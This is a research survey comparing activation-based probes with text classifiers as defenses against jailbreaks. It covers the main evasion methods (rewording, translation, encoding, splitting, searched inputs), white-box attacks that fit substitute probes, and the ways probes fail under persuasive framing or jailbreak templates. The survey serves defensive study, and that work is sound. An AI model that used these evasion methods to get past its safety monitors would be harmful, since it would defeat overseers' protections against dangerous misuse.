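# Do defenses that act on a model's internal activations resist evasion better than text filters?

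## Text filters, activation defenses and what counts as evasion

Some people ask large language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT for help with serious harm, like making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer from a model that would have refused the plain question. Companies that deploy a model therefore often put further defenses around it.

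A text filter is a program that inspects the words going into or coming out of a model and blocks what looks harmful. Latent-space defenses, which are newer, work on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers disagree about which is harder to evade. Some argue that a model must work out what a request means before it can answer, so its activations should reveal a harmful request however it is worded. Others reply that an attacker can make activations look harmless too, and that a good text classifier is at least as hard to evade.

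### From request to reply

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. An activation is the vector that one layer computes for one token. For a request of 100 tokens, a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector produces 4,600 activations, or nearly 19 million numbers.

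A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. No activation can therefore represent the whole request until the model reaches the last token of the user's instruction, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. A few template tokens follow the instruction. At the last of these, the final layer produces the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

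A defender can intervene at almost any point along this path. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, distinguish six stages. The first is training, before any request arrives. Next, an input guard screens the prompt, and input modification rewrites it or adds safety instructions. Other defenses intervene inside the model while it runs. Output refinement then revises the reply, and an output guard screens the reply together with the request. Text filters are input or output guards. Activation defenses act while the model runs or, if developers train on the activations, during training. One common type, the probe, scores a request so that the system can block it, as an input guard does, but takes its input from inside the model.

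### The range of text filters

Text filters vary widely in ability. The least capable are surface filters, which do not model meaning. A keyword list is the simplest example, and *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) notes that determined attackers often find variants that get past such rules. A perplexity filter is slightly more sophisticated. It uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is (perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) and blocks anything above a threshold. Gibberish scores higher than fluent prose.

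*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, on the near-gibberish prompts that automated attack searches tended to produce at the time. The filter caught all of them. It let through every plainly worded request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, because the researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in that collection. It also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Improbable text is only loosely connected with harm. Code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally improbable, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that they can raise false alarms.

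Text classifiers are separate models that learn the distinction from labeled examples. Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model to sort prompts and replies into risk categories. Meta's Prompt Guard has a narrower purpose, which is to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model processes). A developer can also skip the special training and ask a general-purpose language model to act as a judge of whether a text is harmful.

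Specialized classifiers and general models have different strengths. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On plainly worded material, the best specialized classifiers matched the best general models at 93–96% detection, and specialized classifiers ran about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, the general models had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. A model's performance as a judge also depends heavily on its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one model with several judging prompts and found that it caught between 11% and 93% of injections hidden in outside material, depending on the wording.

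Classifiers also differ in how much of the conversation they get. An input classifier judges the request, an output-only classifier judges the reply alone, and an exchange classifier judges the reply together with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted the exchange design at Anthropic after attackers had persuaded models to answer in a kind of code, using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Such a reply can look harmless on its own, but the request often shows what the names stand for.

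Whether activation defenses beat text filters depends on the text filter and the dataset. In Fomin's tests, an activation probe caught 64.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 36.7% for Prompt Guard 2 and 97.4% for Llama Guard. On jailbreaks, the probe caught 59.5% and Llama Guard only 28.9%. The probe wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard and 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

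### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input and outputs a harm score. The simplest is the linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is an activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples labeled harmful or harmless.

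For example, a toy model might have activations with only two entries and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A plainly harmful request gives h = (2, 1), so w·h + b = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the score is 0.88. A harmless request with h = (0.5, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and a score of 0.27. If someone disguises the harmful request and its activation moves to (1.2, 1), the sum falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.60. The probe still flags the disguised request at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.7.

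With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags every activation on one side of the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1. Researchers use the term "obfuscated activations" for cases where an attacker finds an input whose activation falls on the other side while the model still gives the harmful answer. Much of the dispute is about whether attackers can do this reliably in thousands of dimensions instead of two.

A prompt has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, and its error rates can depend heavily on that rule. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a linear probe on cyberattack requests placed inside very long prompts. When the probe averaged over all tokens, it missed 99.13% of the requests, because a few harmful tokens barely changed the average. Using the highest value of a running average instead cut the misses to 1.73%,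 but raised the share of ordinary long prompts that the probe flagged from 0.5% to 13.55%.

The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting high-stakes conversations, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

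Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, for example by adding a fixed vector that makes refusal more likely. Gated steering does this only when a test on the activations flags the input as harmful.

### Kinds of evasion

A disguised input is a harmful request written to hide its meaning from the defense while staying clear enough for the model to act on. The simplest disguise is rewording, in which the attacker changes the vocabulary, adds a persuasive justification, or sets the request inside a story or role-play. Translation moves the request into another language, preferably one the filter handles poorly. Encoding puts it in a cipher or some other notation that the model can still interpret. Splitting scatters fragments of the request through a longer text, or over several turns of a conversation, for the model to put together. The attacker may also ask the model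 to disguise its reply.

A fluent rewording gets past a keyword list and keeps perplexity low. An encoded request also avoids the forbidden words, but its text may be improbable enough to trigger a perplexity filter.

Disguising text hinders the attacker too, because the model has to decode it. Waibl and colleagues could not obtain usable translations into less common languages for 74 of their test prompts, even after five attempts at each. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that combine splitting with disguised replies. Its accuracy was 74.2% without disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

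Searched inputs differ from other kinds of evasion because they depend on a particular target. An algorithm, or another language model, tries one variation after another and keeps whatever works against that target. The result may involve rewording or encoding, or it may look like nothing a person would write. Waibl and colleagues left such prompts out of their benchmark because a prompt tuned to defeat one model is little evidence of how well a filter detects attacks in general. Evasion of machine-learning classifiers is older than today's language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early known instances to 1988 and then cites work on spam filters in 2004.

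### Measuring evasion

Three rates appear throughout this literature. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that a detector fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer from the whole defended system.

An attack can go undetected at the input and still fail. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, describe the system as an input filter, a model and an output filter, and count an attack as successful only if it passes both filters and produces a harmful answer. An attack that works on the model alone may be blocked by the output filter, and one that passes both filters may produce a useless answer.

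The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Some researchers average over attempts, while others count a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. Luo and Han use the second method. With undisguised requests to Vicuna, an older open model, their success rate rose from 58% with five attempts per goal to 98% with 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 5% to 9%. Two published success rates may therefore differ only because one study allowed more attempts.

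For detectors, the bigger problem is the threshold. Lowering it reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. As Mishra and colleagues put it, "any monitor catches more by flagging more." In the toy example above, a threshold of 0.2 would easily have caught the disguised request, but it would also have flagged the harmless one.

One of Kramár and colleagues' probes missed far fewer attacks than the one they selected, but it flagged too much harmless text to deploy to real users. It missed 0.8% of known jailbreaks, against 2.41% for the selected probe, and 3.94% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories, against 42.46%. It flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts, against 1.23% for the selected probe, and 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security, against 11.48%.

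A text classifier's high detection rate can also be misleading. One small classifier in Fomin's tests detected 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A program that flagged 82.4% of all prompts at random would catch the same share of attacks, so most of the classifier's detection rate could be achieved without any ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts.

The remedy is to calibrate the detectors, setting each one's threshold so that they all flag the same share of harmless inputs, before comparing what they miss. For example, Mishra and colleagues compared probes with the protected model's own refusals by setting each probe to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The shared rate has to be low for the comparison to be meaningful in practice. A service that gets a million harmless requests a day would block 1,000 of them at a false positive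 rate of 0.1% and 100,000 at a rate of 10%.

Language models used as judges are hard to compare with probes at the same false positive rate, because they usually return only a verdict, without an adjustable threshold. In Fomin's tests, the judging prompt that caught 93% of injections flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs, and the one that caught 11% flagged 1.4%. A fair comparison sets the probe's threshold to match the judge's false positive rate.

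Detectors calibrated to flag the same share of one harmless dataset can still flag different shares of another. Cunningham and colleagues set all their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another. In a separate test in the same paper, probes that flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

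A probe may rank requests well and still be hard to use. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same material. A hypothetical probe might score one pair 0.9 and 0.7 and another 0.6 and 0.4, with the harmful request scoring higher in each. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests would also block the harmless one at 0.7.

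### Static tests, adaptive attacks and what the attacker knows

A static test uses existing attacks that were not designed against the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or searched for against that particular defense. Static tests and adaptive attacks can give very different results, and much of the disagreement over activation defenses stems from which results people trust.

Static tests vary in difficulty. Fomin trained probes on a pool of datasets and first tested them on fresh examples from the same sources. The probability that a random attack scored above a random harmless prompt was 0.996. When he held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the probability fell to 0.912. The held-out test is a much better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but nobody in it is trying to evade the probe, and Fomin says it does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers.

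Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a similar warning about their otherwise careful comparison in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, partly on prompts written by skilled human attackers. The attackers had been targeting other models and had neither knowledge of the detectors nor access to them. Kramár and colleagues call their set of story-like rewrites "Adaptive Red Teaming," but a language model wrote each story in a single try with no feedback from the probe, so the set is a static test in the sense used here.

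The harder test is warranted because, according to NIST, researchers have often published defenses that do well against weak attacks and then fail against stronger ones. Researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs in one evaluation and 13 defenses in another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore reports only attacks by an adversary who knows the defense.

The strength of an adaptive attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the defense can only reuse tricks that worked elsewhere. If attackers can see whether each request was blocked, they can do better by repeatedly making small changes to the request and checking the result. NIST calls this a decision-based attack and reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against conventional classifiers. Access to the detector's numerical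 score makes it easier to find a request that gets through, which is a reason for providers to keep the score private.

A white-box attacker has the most access, with the full weights of both the model and the defense. This attacker can compute every activation and the probe's exact score, then work backwards from the score to find changes to the input that would lower it. Other attackers have only part of this access. With an open model, for instance, anyone can compute the activations, but the provider may keep the probe's w and b secret. The attacker can then train a substitute probe, find an attack that evades it, and test whether the same attack works on the real probe.

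NIST supports white-box testing because it shows how a defense fares against the worst-case adversary. Such tests can still look unfair to the defender. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out a probe instead of fooling it, and when a company keeps its weights private, the usual attacker sees little more than whether a request went through. Withstanding a white-box attack is strong evidence for a defense, but one that fails may still be useful against people who know much less.

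## The case for activations: a model must understand a request to answer it

The main argument for reading activations starts from what the attacker needs: a disguised request is only worth sending if the model can still answer it. The argument has four steps:

1. To give a useful answer to a harmful request, a model must recover the request's meaning.
2. Once it has done so, its activations carry that meaning.
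3. Requests that mean the same thing produce similar activations, even if their wording, language or notation differs.
4. A probe trained on some wordings will therefore recognize others that were not in its training data.

"Understanding" here means only that the model's computation distinguishes a request for a poison recipe from a request for a soup recipe, which it must do to answer either one.

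A text classifier also has to understand a request to judge it, but it may not be able to. Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, since every request has to go through both. A model with 70 billion parameters might understand a request in an obscure language or a cipher that a classifier with 7 billion can't. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) connects this with "mismatched generalization", in which a model learns many languages and notations from its general training data, but its safety training covers far fewer. A probe avoids the capability gap because it takes its input from the protected model. If developers replace that model with a better one, they have to retrain the probe, but the new probe then benefits from the better model's understanding without further work.

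Each step of this argument can fail. A model that recovers only part of a request's meaning may still give a partly useful answer, as Claude Opus 4 did under the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The meaning may be present in the activations but not at the layer and token that the probe reads, or not in a form that a small classifier can use. Even if ordinary rewordings produce similar activations, an attacker may still find inputs that produce obfuscated activations, which the probe misses.

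### Features shared across languages

Some of the earlier evidence for shared meaning came from Anthropic's interpretability paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of up to about 34 million. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. One responded to both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge.

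When such a feature was strongly active, the concept was almost always present. A defense also needs the feature to be active whenever the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested the idea on prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on activations and tested them on prompts they had translated into other languages and encodings. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 being chance. A classifier on the raw activations reached 0.90, and one that used dictionary features reached 0.96.

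They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Both kinds of classifier had also learned to associate a certain style of formatting with harmlessness, because that style happened to be common among the harmless training examples. Activations represent a text's style as well as its meaning, and a probe can learn to rely on either.

### OMNIGUARD

Verma and colleagues built their detector, OMNIGUARD, directly on the idea of shared meaning. They first looked for the layer of Llama-3.3-70B where a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence to get a single vector, Emb, and computed a universality score:

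U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Emb(eᵢ), Emb(lᵢ)) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(Emb(eᵢ), Emb(lⱼ))

Here e₁ to e_N are English sentences, l₁ to l_N are their translations, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average between a sentence and the translation of a different sentence.

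Suppose two sentences have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to their own translations, and 0.4 and 0.3 to each other's translations. The score is the difference between the averages, 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. The subtraction matters because a layer might give nearly the same vector to every sentence, which would make all the similarities close to 1 but the score close to 0.

The researchers computed the score for 53 natural languages and 20 encodings. For natural languages, it peaked at layer 57 of 81, so they used that layer. On four toxicity datasets, a classifier on layer 57 averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% on layer 10 and 59.1% on the last layer.

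The researchers translated 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, to make training data for OMNIGUARD. They trained a small neural network on 37 of the 73 languages and encodings and kept the rest for testing. Average accuracy was 86.22% on the natural languages and 73.06% on the encodings. The table compares OMNIGUARD with three text classifiers.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
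|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.25% | 85.56% | 73.06% |
| PolyGuard | 94.47% | 79.22% | 21.28% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.23% | 75.84% | 24.74% |
| AegisGuard (defensive version) | 88.14% | 76.26% | 83.21% |

PolyGuard performed best of the four in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, such as English or Spanish. It is a seven-billion-parameter classifier trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Its accuracy fell sharply on encodings, as did Llama Guard 3's, as we would expect from the capability gap. On six benchmarks that were already multilingual, OMNIGUARD averaged 86.36% and PolyGuard 83.19%, though OMNIGUARD led on only three of the six.

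Some of PolyGuard's deficit seems to come from its training data rather than its size. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same 37 languages and encodings as OMNIGUARD and tested both on the remaining 36, where OMNIGUARD led by 6.8 points (81.88% against 75.13%). Before the fine-tuning, OMNIGUARD had led by 18.8 points on the same English benchmarks, averaged over all 73 languages and encodings. Both detectors had trained on encodings similar to some of the "unseen" ones, though, because 14 of the 20 encodings are variants of one simple cipher and six of those variants were in the training set.

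A bigger problem is that the paper reports accuracy without false positive rates. Five of the seven translated benchmarks appear to contain only harmful prompts, since a classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to 0% on them. It scored about 50% on the other two, which suggests that half of their prompts are harmless. PolyGuard beat OMNIGUARD on both, by 1.7 and 1.5 points. OMNIGUARD's large lead on the translated benchmarks therefore comes from the five where flagging more prompts can only raise accuracy.

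The same doubt applies to the 83.21% that AegisGuard's defensive version scored on encodings, the highest figure in that column. The permissive version scored only 44.22%, so the defensive version may simply have flagged most text that looked strange. That would block encoded attacks, but also harmless encoded text.

### Requests that the model cannot decode

OMNIGUARD does worse on encodings because Llama-3.3-70B represents their meaning poorly. The model's activations for an encoded sentence were not much closer to those for its English original than to those for unrelated sentences. The universality score, which measures this difference, was much lower for encodings than for natural languages at every relevant layer.

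Verma and colleagues then tested how well the model handled each language and encoding by having it classify translated film reviews as positive or negative. OMNIGUARD's accuracy generally rose with the model's, but it was also fairly high for some encodings in which the model did little better than chance. Perhaps a few recognizable fragments are enough to suggest harm but not to judge a review. Or the classifier may have learned to treat garbled text as suspicious, which would raise its measured accuracy on benchmarks with only harmful prompts.

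The limit was sharp in a test with images, which used a separate classifier trained on the activations of Molmo-7B, a model that accepts pictures. The classifier caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests in each of four sets of pictures where the text was rotated, mirrored or otherwise disguised, but only 0.4% when the text was in a standard computer encoding. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a standalone classifier, flagged 98.8% of those encoded requests.

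The understanding argument therefore holds only for inputs that the protected model can decode. Its defenders can reply that a model that cannot decode a request cannot answer it either, so missing the request does little harm. This reply is convincing when decoding fails completely, and it suggests that some of OMNIGUARD's misses on encoded requests don't matter. Accuracy figures cannot show how many, because every miss lowers accuracy equally, whether or not the model could have answered the request.

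This argument is weaker when the model only half understands a request. The model may understand enough to give a partly useful answer but too little for the probe to detect. A model that writes out its reasoning might also decode a cipher step by step in its reply, so the meaning would not yet be in the activations when a probe reads the prompt. A probe that keeps reading during the reply could still catch it.

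A probe can miss a disguised request even when the model decodes it well. Verma and colleagues also tested harmful requests rewritten as computer code, using a classifier trained only on English prose. Accuracy was about 50%, even though Llama-3.3-70B reads code well. With fewer than five examples of the new format, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This suggests that the activations already contained the meaning and the classifier needed only a small adjustment to use it. However, the test was fairly easy, because the harmful prompts were instructions and the harmless ones came from a collection of online comments. The extra examples may have taught the classifier to tell instructions from comments.

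### Whether one probe works in every language

Models often answer harmful requests in less common languages that they would refuse in English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) that in many cases the models detect the harm but fail to act on it. Across three open models and 23 languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

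They then computed a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts. A new prompt's harm score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

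This is good evidence that a probe can detect harm that the model's own refusals miss. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so a threshold set on English could be too high. For example, harmful prompts might score around 2 in English and 0.8 in Swahili, while harmless ones score around 0 and −0.5. Harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate within each language, but a threshold of 1 would miss the harmful Swahili prompts. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labeled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

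Balani and Panda (2026) object in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the harmless prompts in such tests are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts ask for help with crimes and the harmless ones ask for recipes or summaries, a probe can separate them by topic or phrasing. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with prompts from XSTest, a dataset whose harmless questions are worded like harmful ones.

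With the easy prompts, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With XSTest, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 in French, Spanish and Mandarin, but only 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and 0.56, barely above chance, in Amharic. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern.

Bad translation could explain some of this. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet moving from easy to hard prompts lowered AUC by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The check compares characters, so it could miss a single mistranslated word that turns a harmless question into a harmful one. I expect such errors to matter most in this dataset.

 

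Another multilingual study, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), helps to reconcile the two papers. It trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages on harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure. The probes worked well in all but the lowest-resource languages, with AUCs of 0.85 or more. But their directions differed from the English probe's by 40–65° in high-resource languages and by nearly 90° in the lowest-resource ones, where an English probe's score would carry almost no information. These angles probably overstate the difference, because with thousands of dimensions and only 385 pairs of prompts, two probes for the same concept can differ by chance. Still, the results suggest that a probe trained on a language can often detect harm in it even when a probe trained on English does so badly.

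Probes in other settings also do worse when harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart. In *The Entanglement Wall*, AUC fell from 0.996–0.999 on broad data to 0.701–0.860 on harmful and harmless requests matched by topic. This indirectly makes evasion easier, because a defender who raises the threshold to let the harmless requests through also lets through more disguised harmful ones.

### Which token and layer to read

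Many probes read only the last token of the prompt, because its activation can draw on everything before it. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how well this works when a harmful request sits inside a jailbreak template, such as a role-play. On three open models, last-token probes caught about 95% of the plain requests, but 87%, 72% and 64% of the same requests inside templates. Making the probes larger did not reliably help.

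For 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request within the template. In every case, the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens, but the score had dropped by the end of the prompt. High scores in the middle of a prompt are common, however, which weakens this as evidence for the understanding argument. When Doda used the highest score at any token, the probe flagged every jailbreak and also every harmless XSTest prompt.

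Tracking how the activations changed over the whole request worked better, because they contained useful information that a probe at a single token could not detect. Doda fitted one statistical model to activation sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then checked which model made a new sequence more likely. This caught 97–98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6–15% of the XSTest prompts, while the last-token probes flagged 23–36% of the XSTest prompts.

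The best layer also varies with the task. In Balani and Panda's tests on Qwen, layer 13 of 28 best separated harmful prompts from unrelated harmless ones, while layer 23 was best for the lookalikes in XSTest. On Aya, the corresponding layers were 3 and 20 of 32. A probe that does well at an early layer may therefore be relying on fairly superficial differences. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that self-harm content was easiest to detect at 93–97% of the model's depth, and that the misses were mostly figurative language, legal or news contexts, and pop culture references.

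Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that instead read the outputs of a layer's individual components scored 7–12% higher on chemistry prompts, measured by a log-scale version of AUC.

### Combining layers

If no single layer is best for everything, a detector can use all of them, as Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) do with a system called SIREN in *LLM Safety From Within*. They average each layer's activations over the tokens and train a linear probe on every layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights toward zero. From each layer they keep only the activation entries with the largest weights, which left 571 of about 32,700 entries in one version for Llama-3.2-1B.

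SIREN then multiplies the entries from layer l by a weight that depends on how well that layer's probe did on validation data:

αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here fₗ is the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items flagged. The scores of the worst and best layers are f_min and f_max, so the weights range from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. A small neural network then uses all the weighted entries to classify the item as harmful or harmless.

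On Qwen3-4B, SIREN averaged an F1 of 86.7 over seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard, a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model. With the three other models tested, SIREN's average lead was between 4 and 15 points. Since both detectors in each pair start from the same model, a difference in capability between the underlying models cannot explain these leads. But SIREN was trained on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, while the text classifiers were tested as released. Part of its lead may come from learning how each benchmark's creators distinguished harmful from harmless content.

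Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, also use the order of the layers. Their detector, HERALD, finds a harm direction for each layer and measures how closely the last token's activation aligns with it. For harmful prompts, this alignment tends to start near zero and rise steadily through the layers, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD summarizes the curve in seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first passes a threshold. A classifier with only 288 parameters then uses these numbers to label the prompt harmful or harmless.

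With OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks, compared with 87.8 for the best of four text classifiers. With the other three models, it averaged between 84.7 and 86.3, below that classifier. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, Mohammad and Bayazıt's figures show HERALD beating every text classifier only with OLMo2-7B, when it scored 98.4 and the best classifier scored 96.9. It scored between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other models, although they write that it beat every text classifier whichever model it used.

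The two studies found different gains from the extra layers. The best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of about 79, nearly 8 points below SIREN, while HERALD beat its best single layer by only about 1 point. SIREN uses a neural network on all the layers, whereas the single-layer probe is linear, so some of the 8 points may come from the more powerful classifier. Neither study tested encoded requests, which gave OMNIGUARD's single layer the most trouble.

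## The case for text classifiers: a separate and stronger reader

A probe's only input is the protected model's activations, so it benefits from the model's understanding but is also exposed to whatever an attacker does to the model. A jailbreak changes how the model processes a request, which changes those activations. A text classifier runs the same words through a different network, so an attacker who has confused the protected model still has to confuse the classifier.

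Supporters of text classifiers add that a separate model can be as large as the defender's budget allows. It can decode encoded text step by step, check the reply along with the request, and protect many models without being retrained for each one.

### Why separation might matter

Mishra and colleagues describe a probe's score as a mixture of two signals:

score = a·J + b·P + noise

Here J is a judgment of how harmful the request is, P is the model's inclination to refuse it, and a and b are weights. Suppose a = b = 1 and the probe's threshold is 3. A harmful request with J = 2 and P = 2 scores about 4, so the probe flags it. If a persuasive framing leaves J unchanged but lowers P to 0.5, the score drops to 2.5, and the probe misses the request when the model is also more willing to answer it. A separate classifier cannot fail in this way, because its score does not include the protected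 model's inclination to refuse.

Nobody can measure a and b directly, so the researchers compared pairs of models on prompts that one model refused and the other answered. If a probe's scores on those prompts follow its own model's refusals, P must contribute a good deal. Their statistic is 0 for any score that doesn't depend on which model is being protected, such as a text classifier's. It was about 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal. For Latent Guard, a published probe that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, the statistic was 0.04 when the probe read the last token of the instruction and 0.23 when it read the last template token before the reply.

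A probe that reads the earlier token is nearly independent of the model's decision, but it detects harmful requests poorly. At the false positive rate of the model's own refusals, typically 4.5%, Latent Guard caught 23% of reworded harmful requests when it read the earlier token and 44% when it read the later one. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't depend on the protected model, caught 39.5%.

Better probes narrowed the gap. At the earlier token, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind caught 31.5%, and a small neural network caught 36%. Because Llama Guard 3 had its own training data, the researchers also trained classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings, using the same examples as the probes. These caught 32.7% and 34.9%, about the same as the probes.

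Persuasive framing worsened Latent Guard's performance in all 15 models, as expected from the separateness argument. But the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind still performed well, and its AUC on persuasive requests was 0.11 higher than the corresponding text-embedding classifier's. With enough training data, a probe can apparently learn to correct for the effect of persuasive framing.

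### How large a classifier a probe can match

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, suggests how much detection a defender gives up by using a probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and text classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The text classifiers used roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the protected model. The best probes did better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one. A probe that averaged its input over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier.

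A defender willing to use 9% more compute could therefore beat every probe in the study. The probes seem to have been limited by their simplicity, though, because retraining the model's final layer as a classifier got much better results from the same activations. The retrained layer performed about as well as the 25% text classifier, with an illustrative compute overhead of about 4%. Probes have also improved. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well on previously collected attacks as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

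The researchers warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. Their own test could not show this because the human attackers had been targeting other models, so the probes largely avoided the disadvantage expected from their lack of separation.

### Encoded requests

A text classifier can be a large model, and it can write out its reasoning to decode a request before judging it. Both options help answer the main objection to text classifiers, which is that a small classifier may be unable to decode a request that the protected model understands (the capability gap). *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a growing body of research on classifiers that reason. One such classifier, GuardReasoner, judges the complete request and reply, according to *ReasoningGuard* (2025).

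A fix that needs less compute is to decode the text before classifying it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) does this for one common encoding, because its small classifier cannot otherwise tell harmful prompts in that encoding from harmless ones. This fix works only for encodings the developer has anticipated.

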